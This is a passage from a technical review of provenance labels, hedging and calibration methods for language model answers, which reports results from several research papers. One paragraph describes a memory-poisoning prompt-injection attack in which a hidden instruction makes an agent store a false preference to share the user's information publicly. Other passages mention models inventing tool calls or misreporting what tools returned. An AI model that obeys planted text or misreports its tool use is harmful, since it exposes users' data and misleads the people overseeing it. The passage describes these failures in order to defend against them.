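A system can also decide how firmly to state a claim based on where it came from rather than how confident the model sounds. The labels "observed", "derived" and "hypothesis" in the museum example work this way.

### Several ways to be supported

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) that the verdict "supported" covers claims that deserve very different amounts of scrutiny. One of their examples uses the source text "The cat sat on the mat".

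| Question | Answer | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the cat sit on? | "The cat sat on the mat" | Quotation |
| What did the cat sit on? | It sat on the mat | Partial paraphrase |
| Is the cat able to sit? | Yes | Deduction |
| Did an animal sit on the mat? | Yes | Deduction with an added assumption, that a cat is an animal |

They also gave four commercial AI systems a paragraph from the quarterly report of an invented company, Acme, and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million exactly, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third answered in a full sentence about "revenue", although the report's figure was for "total revenue", so it had assumed that the user meant total revenue. A checker could mark all of these answers as supported. If the user asks whether Acme is doing well, the system also has to choose a standard for doing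 well, which it can't get from the report.

Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see the label "supported" will stop asking how the source supports the claim. A developer could have the model state quotations without hedging and name the assumption behind any conclusion that depends on one.

Their paper is a workshop proposal, and they haven't yet tested the categories on annotators or readers. They plan to find out whether people can reliably tell the relations apart. They foresee a difficulty because almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise. Even "the cat is able to sit" assumes that the cat hasn't injured itself since. Without a limit on what counts as an assumption, the last category could absorb most of the others.

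### Four common rules

Several systems published in 2026 turn this idea into rules that software can apply. The details differ, but four rules are common:

1. **Assign the status at the source.** The software that fetches or generates a claim records its origin, such as a document, a tool, the user or the model's memory. The model doesn't choose the label afterwards.
2. **No conclusion outranks its weakest premise.**
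3. **Anyone may lower a status**, for instance because the source is out of date or another source disagrees.
4. **A status rises only on new evidence or a valid derivation.** Repeating, rewording or storing a claim doesn't count.

Suppose the model adds that the Skerry Lamp Museum turned fifty in 2024. That is true if the museum opened in 1974, but that year is a guess, so the anniversary is a guess too. Without the second rule, the text could present the anniversary as a fact, and a reader might take it as confirmation of the year.

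The weakest premise only sets an upper limit on the conclusion's status. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The rules allow a system that labels each premise "probable" to give the conclusion the same label, though it is much less certain than any of them. They also permit a lower label but don't require one.

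### How the designs differ

A system called PAGR sorts claims into three strata: base, derived and hypothesis. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes an architecture, EG-VAR, with four grades of evidence: verified, supported, plausible and speculative. EG-VAR has a rule for lowering a grade but none for raising one. A plausible claim can still become verified, but only if the system produces new evidence for it from the data.

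EG-VAR produces that evidence with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model requests values from a table through a tool and then proposes a proof of its answer. Lean accepts the answer as verified only if the proof is valid and starts from values that the tool returned.

A tool can confirm that a table cell contains "Alabama", but that alone doesn't establish that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV. For each table, a curator has to define in advance what the cells mean. If that definition is wrong, the system can certify a false claim.

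Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, combines a claim's origin with a confidence score. The score is the lower of two numbers: the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the share of eight further samples that agree with the answer. A fixed table then determines the wording:

| Origin | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | Decline | Strong hedge | State flatly |
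| Retrieved document | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | State flatly |
| Inference | Decline | Strong hedge | Mild hedge |
| User, in this session | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Mild hedge |

Under this table, the system never states an inference flatly, even if its premises are certain and the derivation is valid. EG-VAR treats the same inference as verified. The two designs differ on whether a claim is doubtful because it is inferred, or only if a premise is weak or a step is faulty.

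Agents that keep notes between sessions also need rules for their memory. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives every stored item a type. Observed events and attributed reports count as grounded. Derivations, interpretations and recorded beliefs keep links to whatever they depend on. The remaining types, which include hypotheses, unverified search results and the model's own background knowledge, count as unverified. Promoting an item creates a new entry with its own links and never overwrites the old one. The new entry can't be an observed event or an attributed report if anything it depends on is unverified. A message from the user can establish that the user reported something, but not that the agent observed it.

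The number of sources can also be misleading when the sources aren't independent. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) labels each new claim a hypothesis and promotes it when a second, independent publisher confirms it. Outlets with the same owner count as one source. A method by He and Yu traces each item back to its original sources and treats two items as independent only if they have none in common, so ten summaries of one press release count as one source.

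Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, calculate a label from several scores instead. Their rules run in a fixed order, and the first one that fits decides the label. For example, an evidence score below 0.05 gives "speculative", and a freshness score below 0.30 gives "outdated" if no earlier rule has applied. If the system couldn't measure something, it must record the value as unknown, with a reason, rather than as zero. The model's stated confidence can still affect the label, because a claim can get "probable" with an evidence score of at least 0.35 and a stated confidence of at least 0.45.

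### Semantic laundering and tool receipts

Semantic laundering happens when a system relabels a guess as an observation without new evidence. For example, an assistant might guess that a museum opened in 1974 and save the year in its notes. A week later, it searches the notes with a tool and finds "opened in 1974". If the software labels everything a tool returns as "observed", it will label the guess that way too.

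He and Yu describe how an attacker could exploit the same weakness. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, claiming that the user prefers to share information publicly. An agent reads the document, and its model condenses the claim into the user's profile while consolidating the agent's memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the profile and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." If the agent keeps summarising its own summaries, it may end up with several notes that appear to confirm each other. Tracing them to their origin would show that they all depend on one untrusted document.

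NabaOS relies on tool receipts, which are records of each tool call and its result. The software that runs the tool creates these records, rather than the model. A developer can compare an answer with the receipts to catch a model that invents a tool call or misreports what the tool returned. EG-VAR is stricter, because it requires a proof to start from records that only the software can create.

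A receipt alone doesn't prevent semantic laundering. In the museum example, the search really happened and returned 1974. EG-VAR avoids the problem by allowing only fixed queries on a known source. An agent that can also search its own notes or consult another language model has to record the source each tool draws on, and it should give each result the status of that source. The note about 1974 would then still count as a guess when the agent found it again.

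A receipt also doesn't show that the model used the result. Ozturk and Aydiner found that one of their systems selected the right evidence but cut it before the text reached the model in 118 of the 221 cases where the system had found text containing the answer. A label based on the search log would have attributed those answers to a document, although the model never saw the relevant part. After a repair, the text reached the model in all 221 cases. In a separate small test, Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in the source, and all five answers gave the new value. This is more direct evidence that a model used a source, but they did not complete the full test.

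### Whether labels stop hypotheses from becoming facts

Duggal and colleagues ran the clearest test of status labels. They invented companies and news reports about them, so no model could know the answers from training. Each report came from an outlet belonging to one of four publisher groups, and a separate register listed the owners. A claim counted as established if two groups had reported it and as unconfirmed if only one had.

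The models received this information in one of three formats: the raw reports with the register, a list of claims with their sources, or a list of claims with their status already worked out. The 500 test cases were divided equally among five types. In three of these types, a model could make an unsupported assertion by presenting an unconfirmed claim as fact, relying on a retracted claim, or preferring an unconfirmed claim to an established one.

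The table shows how often each model made such an assertion. The published figures for the smallest model imply that the rates are shares of the 300 cases in which this error was possible.

| Model | Raw reports | Claims with sources | Claims with status |
|---|---|---|---|
| flan-t5-small | 28.1% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| qwen2.5-72b | 32.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.0% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| qwen35-122b | 53.7% | 67.0% | 5.0% |

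The smallest model had trained on 2,000 similar cases but still presented 84% of the unconfirmed claims as fact when given the raw reports, and 71% when given the claims with their sources. It treated two outlets with the same owner as independent confirmation. The three large models had no such training, and they often failed to apply the confirmation rule even though their instructions stated it.

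The large models did worse with a list of sources that gave no status than with raw reports. When given that list, they relied on the retracted claim in almost every case that had one, which accounts for roughly half of their errors. The format with status labels left out retracted claims, so part of the improvement came from deleting those claims rather than from labelling.

The labels also didn't always lead to a hedged answer. gpt-oss-120b tended to answer "unknown" when a claim was unconfirmed, instead of stating the claim and marking it as unconfirmed. This avoided errors but lost the hypotheses that the label was meant to preserve. The model's overall accuracy with labels was only 86%.

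These results show a large drop in errors. However, a program worked out the labels using the same rule that defined the right answers, so the labels were always correct. The experiment shows that models mostly follow a correct label but are poor at working it out themselves. Real publishers may hide their ownership or copy from a common source, and Duggal and colleagues don't claim that their rule would identify independent reports in such cases. The models also only had to give short answers in a fixed form, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would preserve a claim's status when writing a full text.

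The same paper tested ways of building a network of related concepts directly into a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. The concepts brought no reliable benefit in these tests, which didn't use status labels. Putting the status in the prompt as text did work.

### Whether origin adds anything to confidence

A system that already has a confidence score for a claim may not also need the claim's origin. Cochinescu tested this by running the same system with and without the rows for different origins. Without those rows, only the confidence score determined the wording.

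The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and 60 facts about countries and their capitals. A program generated 120 conversations of 24 turns each, including some false corrections from the user. The rate of confidently stated falsehoods was 8.7% when the system stated everything flatly, 3.05% when its rules used only confidence, and 1.82% when they used both confidence and the claim's origin.

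Origin therefore lowered the rate by about 1.2 percentage points, less than the 2 points that Cochinescu had set in advance as a meaningful difference. In a second experiment, which used only agreement between samples as the confidence score, the difference was 0.9 points. Confidence alone accounted for about four fifths of the total reduction in the first experiment. Origin's small effect is uncertain because each version ran only once and the conversations reused the same 60 facts.

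The rule also made the system hedge many true claims. The full system gave 660 answers with a mild hedge, of which 609 were inferences and 51 came from the user. Nearly 97% of the 660 were right. For most of the inferences, the system just looked up a capital city's continent in a table. Under the weakest-premise rule, it could have stated such an answer without a hedge whenever it was sure of the capital.

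The wording separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with the full rules than with a simple confidence threshold (AUROC 0.65 versus 0.72, with overlapping margins of error). An earlier run with a simulated model had looked more promising. In that run, the rate of confidently stated falsehoods was 9.4% when the rules used each claim's origin and 14.1% when they didn't. The weaker result with a real model suggests that the benefit depends on how often claims of each origin are wrong, since demoting all inferences does little good if most of them are right.

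Cochinescu also tested a rule for revising beliefs. The system accepts a user's correction to its memory only if the stored belief was weak or a retrieved document supports the user. The rule rejected 112 of 131 false corrections, but also 15 of 27 true ones. An accepted correction keeps the status of something the user said, so the system still hedges it.

### Answers with a checked proof

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions about tables, chosen because they seemed unambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone, 114 with tools and all 120 with EG-VAR. But in this test, EG-VAR also received a correct formal version of each question, prepared in advance, so it didn't have to interpret the question.

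When the model had to write the formal version itself, the results were different:

| Outcome, out of 120 questions | Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 105 |
| Wrong because of a mistranslated question | 4 | 2 |
| No answer | 8 | 6 |
| Disagreement attributed to an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key | 7 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet thus gave fewer correct answers with EG-VAR than with ordinary tools, 101 against 114. In return, it left some questions unanswered, and anyone can recheck the proofs of the answers it gave. A proof doesn't help if the model translated the question wrongly, because it then proves the wrong statement.

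EG-VAR did better when the table contradicted what the model had learned in training. Ren altered real tables, for instance by setting Italy's economic output to $50, and asked 40 questions that depended on the altered values, 20 with extreme changes and 20 with subtle ones. With tools alone, Sonnet followed the table in 16 of the extreme cases and 18 of the subtle ones. With EG-VAR and prepared formal questions, it followed the table in all 40. When Sonnet wrote the formal questions itself, it still followed the table in all 20 extreme cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 already followed the table in all 40 cases with ordinary tools, so EG-VAR brought no improvement.

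These experiments do compare errors, although the sets of altered tables are small. They don't test demotion, because in them EG-VAR either verified an answer or abstained, and never used its lower grades to present an answer as plausible or speculative.

### Tests that only check the rule

He and Yu tested their memory rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 cases, the agent was about to state something that lacked the necessary support, and in the other five its claims were supported. Their program stopped all 19 of the first kind and kept the five supported ones. Two simpler rules, one of them based on source tags, let through 19 and 18 of the statements that lacked support.

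The cases were structured data with the types and links already filled in, so no language model had to extract claims from a text or write an answer. The result shows that the program follows its rules, as He and Yu say, and that source tags alone would not enforce them. It doesn't show how much less often a working agent would make false statements.

In a similar result from Cochinescu, all 42 of the system's recorded acknowledgements of a mistake matched an entry in its log of changed beliefs. The program could record an acknowledgement only when such an entry existed, so anything below 100% would have been a bug. Tests like these help find software faults, but a system could pass them even if most of its labels were wrong.

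### When the scores behind the labels fail

Ozturk and Aydiner report that the scores themselves can be misleading. One of their measures counted how many words a claim shared with its evidence. On a set of constructed examples, claims that contradicted the evidence scored 0.89 on average, higher than supported claims at 0.78. Changing a number or adding "not" can make a claim contradict its evidence while leaving almost all of its words in place. A claim that the museum displays 213 lamps would score almost as high as one that gave the correct number.

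The measure was even worse at distinguishing contradicted claims from claims that the evidence didn't mention. It almost always gave the contradicted claims more support, when it should have given them less. Its AUROC was 0.008, far below the authors' required minimum of 0.65. According to a later review by one of the authors, the system still records this score next to the label but doesn't use it to choose the label.

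They then built a detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negations. It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a separate set of constructed examples and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported ones. It did much worse on answers from a live model, where the main version flagged 33 of 59 answers with invented content but also 46 of 137 clean ones. Demoting every flagged answer in these two groups would have hedged more clean answers than invented ones. The detector didn't meet the criteria they had set, and they hadn't connected it to the live system.

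The authors have proposed, but not yet run, tests of whether the labels are consistent and whether the system limits its answers when evidence is missing. They did check one real record from the system against six validity requirements. The record met one and failed three, and the program could not measure the other two.

### Labels for the museum answer

The table applies the rules to the four claims about the museum. The third column uses only each claim's origin. The last column uses Cochinescu's table with the detector scores from the earlier example and treats the leaflet as a retrieved document.

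| Claim | Origin | Status by origin | Wording by origin and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum displays 212 lamps. | Leaflet | Observed | State flatly (0.95) |
| It relies on donations. | Inference from the leaflet, plus an assumption | Hypothesis | Strong hedge (0.6) |
| The lens is named after the physicist Fresnel. | Model's memory | Hypothesis | State flatly (0.97) |
| The museum opened in 1974. | Model's memory | Hypothesis | Strong hedge (0.7) |

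The claim about donations, labelled "derived" in an earlier example, would keep that label under the stricter rules only if it followed from the leaflet alone. It also depends on the unsupported assumption that the museum receives no grants, so its weakest premise makes it a hypothesis. Writing "derived, assuming the museum receives no grants" would be more informative than either label, because the visitor would know what to check.

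If status depends only on origin, the correct claim about Fresnel and the invented year have the same status, because the model produced both from memory. If the assistant then finds the claim about Fresnel in an encyclopedia, that claim's status changes to "observed".

The confidence score separates them without a search, but it would miss a wrong year that the model repeated every time. A rule based only on origin would mark that year as a hypothesis, but it would also mark everything else the model produces from memory.

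## Training and prompting models to hedge where they are unsure

Status labels depend on software that tracks where every claim came from. Having the model hedge the claims it is unsure of as it writes would be simpler. By default, models state most of their errors as plainly as their correct answers, but prompting and training can improve this.

### How well hedges mark errors

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models that anyone can download 142 factual questions. They asked only for accurate and concise answers. Each question had a complete version and one without its subject, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers judged the wording of the roughly 1,170 answers.

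The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, but they hedged even fewer of their right ones (11.1%), so a hedge was some indication that an answer was wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40.2% of the time.

As a way of separating right answers from wrong ones, the wording had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. For a signal with only two values, hedged and unhedged,

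AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) ÷ 2

This gives 0.57, close to the published figure, which is based on three levels of wording. The detector in the earlier example of 100 claims reached 0.80.

When the question lacked its subject, the models asked for it or declined to answer in about a third of cases. In the rest they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be due to chance.

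The 75.3% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers grouped words such as "likely" with plain statements. It also varied by model, from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The study included no closed commercial models.

Models hedge more usefully when the prompt asks them to. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used a small model trained on people's ratings of hedging phrases to convert the wording of answers into confidence scores. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, an instruction to hedge when uncertain raised GPT-5-mini's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67. Asking the same model for a numerical confidence instead gave an AUROC of 0.79, so the model had information about its errors that its hedges did not convey.

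### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, a developer could work out what the word means for that model and translate it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, it averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it. If the sentences with "I think" had an average confidence of 0.8, "I think" meant 0.8 for that model on those questions.

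On new questions from the same set, these meanings differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On other sets, they differed by 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a translation table based on one kind of question could be badly wrong for another.

The ranking of hedges from weakest to strongest looked more stable, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as an option. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different question sets was 0.88 with "no hedge" included and 0.27 without it. Models seem better at choosing whether to hedge than at choosing between "possibly" and "probably".

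Giving the model a probability to put into words does not solve this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions of events such as floods and had them describe how likely each event was with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher probabilities. Supplying the exact likelihood, instead of samples from which to work it out, did not fix the problem. A developer who already has a confidence score can avoid the problem by having a program choose the phrase from a fixed table.

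### Prompts that ask for precise hedging

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) introduced MetaFaith, a method for writing prompts that make a model's hedges match its intrinsic confidence. They first tested 16 models on ten sets of questions without asking for any hedges. Average faithfulness was between 0.36 and 0.54, close to or below the 0.5 a model would score if its wording were unrelated to its confidence.

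A MetaFaith prompt describes the model as keenly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. Another language model writes the prompt from a template, and the developer adds it to the system instructions, so the method needs no training. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers also tried prompts without the description of self-awareness. The table shows faithfulness on PopQA.

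| Model | Simple request to hedge | Request with examples of hedges | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of the improvement came without the description, so a developer could get much of the benefit just by showing the model examples of good hedges.

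Accuracy stayed about the same, so MetaFaith marks false claims better but does not remove them. Human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. All of these models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy did not always make hedges more faithful. One such method, which prompts the model to list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, lowered GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

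### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains a model to hedge without having to sample several answers each time someone asks a question. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this in four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
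3. Add the hedge that a fixed table assigns to that share.
4. Fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers.

In the museum example, the model gave 1974 six times, 1981 three times and 1969 once. The training examples would look like this:

| Answer | Share of the other nine that agree | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 5 of 9 (0.56) | It is likely that the museum opened in 1974. |
| 1981 | 2 of 9 (0.22) | It is unlikely that the museum opened in 1981. |
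| 1969 | 0 of 9 (0) | It is impossible that the museum opened in 1969. |

The method needs no answer key because it never checks whether an answer is true, which is also its main limit. The museum opened in 1988, so "likely" matches the model's confidence but is still misleading. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

Training three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions from PopQA raised their faithfulness on other PopQA questions from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, scored almost as high on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77) as it did on PopQA.

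The fine-tuned models did not make fewer errors. OLMo2 13B's accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on questions that people had typed into Google.

The hedges were also often odd. On PopQA, OLMo2 13B described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed a film, for example, it answered that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. Low confidence is justified when a model gives a different name every time, but a reader who wants to know the director learns almost nothing from this answer. If the name is right, calling it "impossible" also makes the statement false, yet the grader would still mark it correct because it only checked whether the right name appeared in the text.

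The answer "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would be more useful. The hedges in the table are easy to replace, and Eikema and colleagues got slightly higher faithfulness with a different set of phrases.

### Steering the model towards doubt

A developer with access to a model's activations can change how certain its answers sound without retraining it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, collected questions that a model had answered with very doubtful wording and others it had answered with very certain wording. They averaged the activations at the end of the questions in each group, then subtracted the certain group's average from the doubtful group's to get a direction in the model's activations. Adding this direction while the model writes makes its answers sound less certain, and subtracting it does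 the opposite.

Ji and colleagues decide how much doubt to add by comparing the model's semantic entropy with the doubt it would normally express. If the answers vary a lot but sound certain, the gap is large, so they push the model strongly towards expressing doubt. They do this only for answers that a detector flags as probable hallucinations.

The table shows average results on three sets of factual questions, as percentages of all questions. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers were confident errors, because the models almost never gave a hedged answer.

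| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Steering reduced confident errors in all four models, partly by making them hedge more of their wrong answers and partly by making them refuse more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points. Hedged wrong answers account for 3.4 points of that drop, and the other 6.7 came from fewer wrong answers, mostly because the model refused more often. The split is similar in Mistral 7B, but hedging accounts for more than half of the drop in the other two models.

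Part of the effect may have little to do with uncertainty. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions reduced confident errors on trivia questions from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the uncertainty direction reduced them to 19.0%. The uncertainty direction worked much better than random ones on the Google questions, where it reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, and random directions reduced them to 35.2%.

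### Why a squared penalty rewards honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurately stating how likely it is to be right. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. This penalty is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 costs on average

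0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Stating 1.0 costs nothing when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its average cost is 0.40. Stating 0.5 costs 0.25. In general, if p is the true chance of being right,

average penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term by adjusting its stated confidence. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence increases the penalty.

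With this penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore add a point for each right answer. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

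A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. The 60% answer would earn an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

The penalty also has to weigh both kinds of mistake equally. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) deliberately gives useful true claims twice as much weight as false ones, so the best confidence to state for a useful claim with a 50% chance of being true is two thirds. A developer who wants stated confidence to match the chance that a claim is true should keep the weights equal and decide separately how much confidence a claim needs.

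### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They then compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference, across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, between that confidence and the share of right answers.

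| | Correct, trained task | Calibration gap | AUROC | Correct, six other tasks | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the trained task, RLCR gave about as many wrong answers as ordinary training did, but it was much better at marking them as uncertain. On the other tasks, it was also slightly more accurate. A calibration gap of 0.21 is still large, so developers should measure the gap again for every new kind of question.

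Unlike MetaFaith and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, RLCR compares a model's confidence with whether its answer is correct. It can therefore teach the model to doubt an answer it gives every time, if something in the question or the model's reasoning indicates that such answers are often wrong. However, RLCR needs training questions with known answers, and the trained model gives one confidence score per answer, which the developer still has to turn into a hedge.

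### Confidence for every claim in a long answer

A biography makes many claims, and each needs its own confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces CURE, which trains a model to reason about a question, list the claims for its answer and give each one a confidence. A program can then drop the least certain claims and show the confidence of the rest.

Training on accuracy and confidence together worked poorly for Liu and Wang. When they added a squared-error term for confidence to the reward for correct claims, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Most claims were correct by then, so high confidence was usually safe. The reward was also calculated over whole answers, and it varied more with which claims an answer contained than with how well the confidence scores fitted them.

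CURE therefore trains confidence and correctness separately. After the model has learned the format, another model corrects confidence scores that don't match a fact-check, leaving the claims unchanged. The model is then trained to prefer the corrected version. A final stage rewards correct claims without adjusting the parts of the text that express confidence.

With Llama 3.1 8B, CURE reduced the share of false claims from 25.5% to 9.8% on LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, and from 54.3% to 34.1% in biographies. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact but fell from 0.69 to 0.68 in biographies. So in biographies, CURE produced fewer false claims but marked the remaining ones no better than the original model's token probabilities did.

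The reward may partly explain the lower error rate. A correct claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 60%. The reward therefore favors leaving out doubtful claims, which is a form of deletion. CURE remained comparable to the original model on a benchmark that measures how many of the expected facts an answer contains, so it doesn't seem to have gained accuracy simply by writing much less.

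### When training data go stale

The hedges in a fixed training set reflect how uncertain the model was when the researchers sampled its answers. Suppose Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches a model to write "unlikely" when it answers questions about the Skerry Lamp Museum, and a later update teaches it that the museum opened in 1988. The model might then give the right year every time and still call it unlikely.

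The developer can sample new answers and repeat the training. For the small models that Eikema and colleagues used, generating the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning a model took about two and a half hours on one processor. Repeating the process for a leading model that changes often would take far more computation.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because it scores confidence against the model's current answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may have worked on unfamiliar tasks partly because the model's confidence had to keep up with its improving accuracy, but they did not test this separately. In CURE, the final stage changes the claims after the model has learned its confidence. During that stage, AUROC rose slightly on LongFact and fell slightly on biographies, so a short period of further training did little harm.

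### When post-training hides the signal

Training that rewards only right answers encourages guessing, and it can also make a model's stated confidence useless. In the RLCR experiment, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level, after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the average probability of the same model's answer tokens still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 on the trained task and 0.60 on the others.

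Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less useful for spotting errors. Huang and colleagues found that it increased the number of errors to which the model assigned very high probability. A developer who wants to use these probabilities for hedging should therefore measure their reliability again after each stage of training.

Post-training does not always make hedging worse. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B. With the best simple request for hedges, average faithfulness rose from 0.52 after the first stage to 0.55 after the last. Without a request, it fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38, so the later stages may have made the model better at following the request.

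### Hedging on rare names

A model may also take a shortcut and hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva warn about this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which introduced the faithfulness test. They cite research that found that models tend to give a standard hedged answer to unfamiliar questions, and that the form of this answer depends on how the fine-tuning data treated unfamiliar examples.

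This shortcut would score fairly high on PopQA, where a model's answers vary most on the obscure questions. Steering may rely on the same shortcut, because Ji and colleagues took the steering direction from activations at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also worked on two other sets of questions, which is some evidence against a shortcut specific to PopQA, but obscure subjects are probably harder in those sets too. A stricter test would take questions about equally obscure people and compare those the model answers the same way every time with those where its answers vary. If the model hedged equally often on both groups, it would be responding to the name rather than to its own uncertainty.

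## How readers use hedged claims

Hedging a doubtful claim helps only if it stops readers from acting on false claims more than it stops them from acting on true ones. In experiments on human readers, hedges worked well when researchers placed them only on errors. Badly placed hedges helped readers who could look up the answer, but probably not those who couldn't.

### A puzzle with a hidden board

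*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person (the Helper) sees a target pattern of four pieces. The AI (the Worker) sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker places one and reports having placed it. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, the Worker has to guess, and the Helper can't see which one it chose.

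The researchers showed recorded turns from earlier games to 210 adults in the UK. Each participant took the Helper's role, rated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece, and decided whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The Worker, which ran on GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece in only 36% of these turns.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same turns:

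- **Generic:** the Worker's original message.
- **Described:** the original message plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- **Hedged:** the described message, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong turns and none of the right ones. The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges.
- **Self-hedged:** the described message, with the same expression of doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty was high.
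- **Visible board:** the original message plus a view of the Worker's board.

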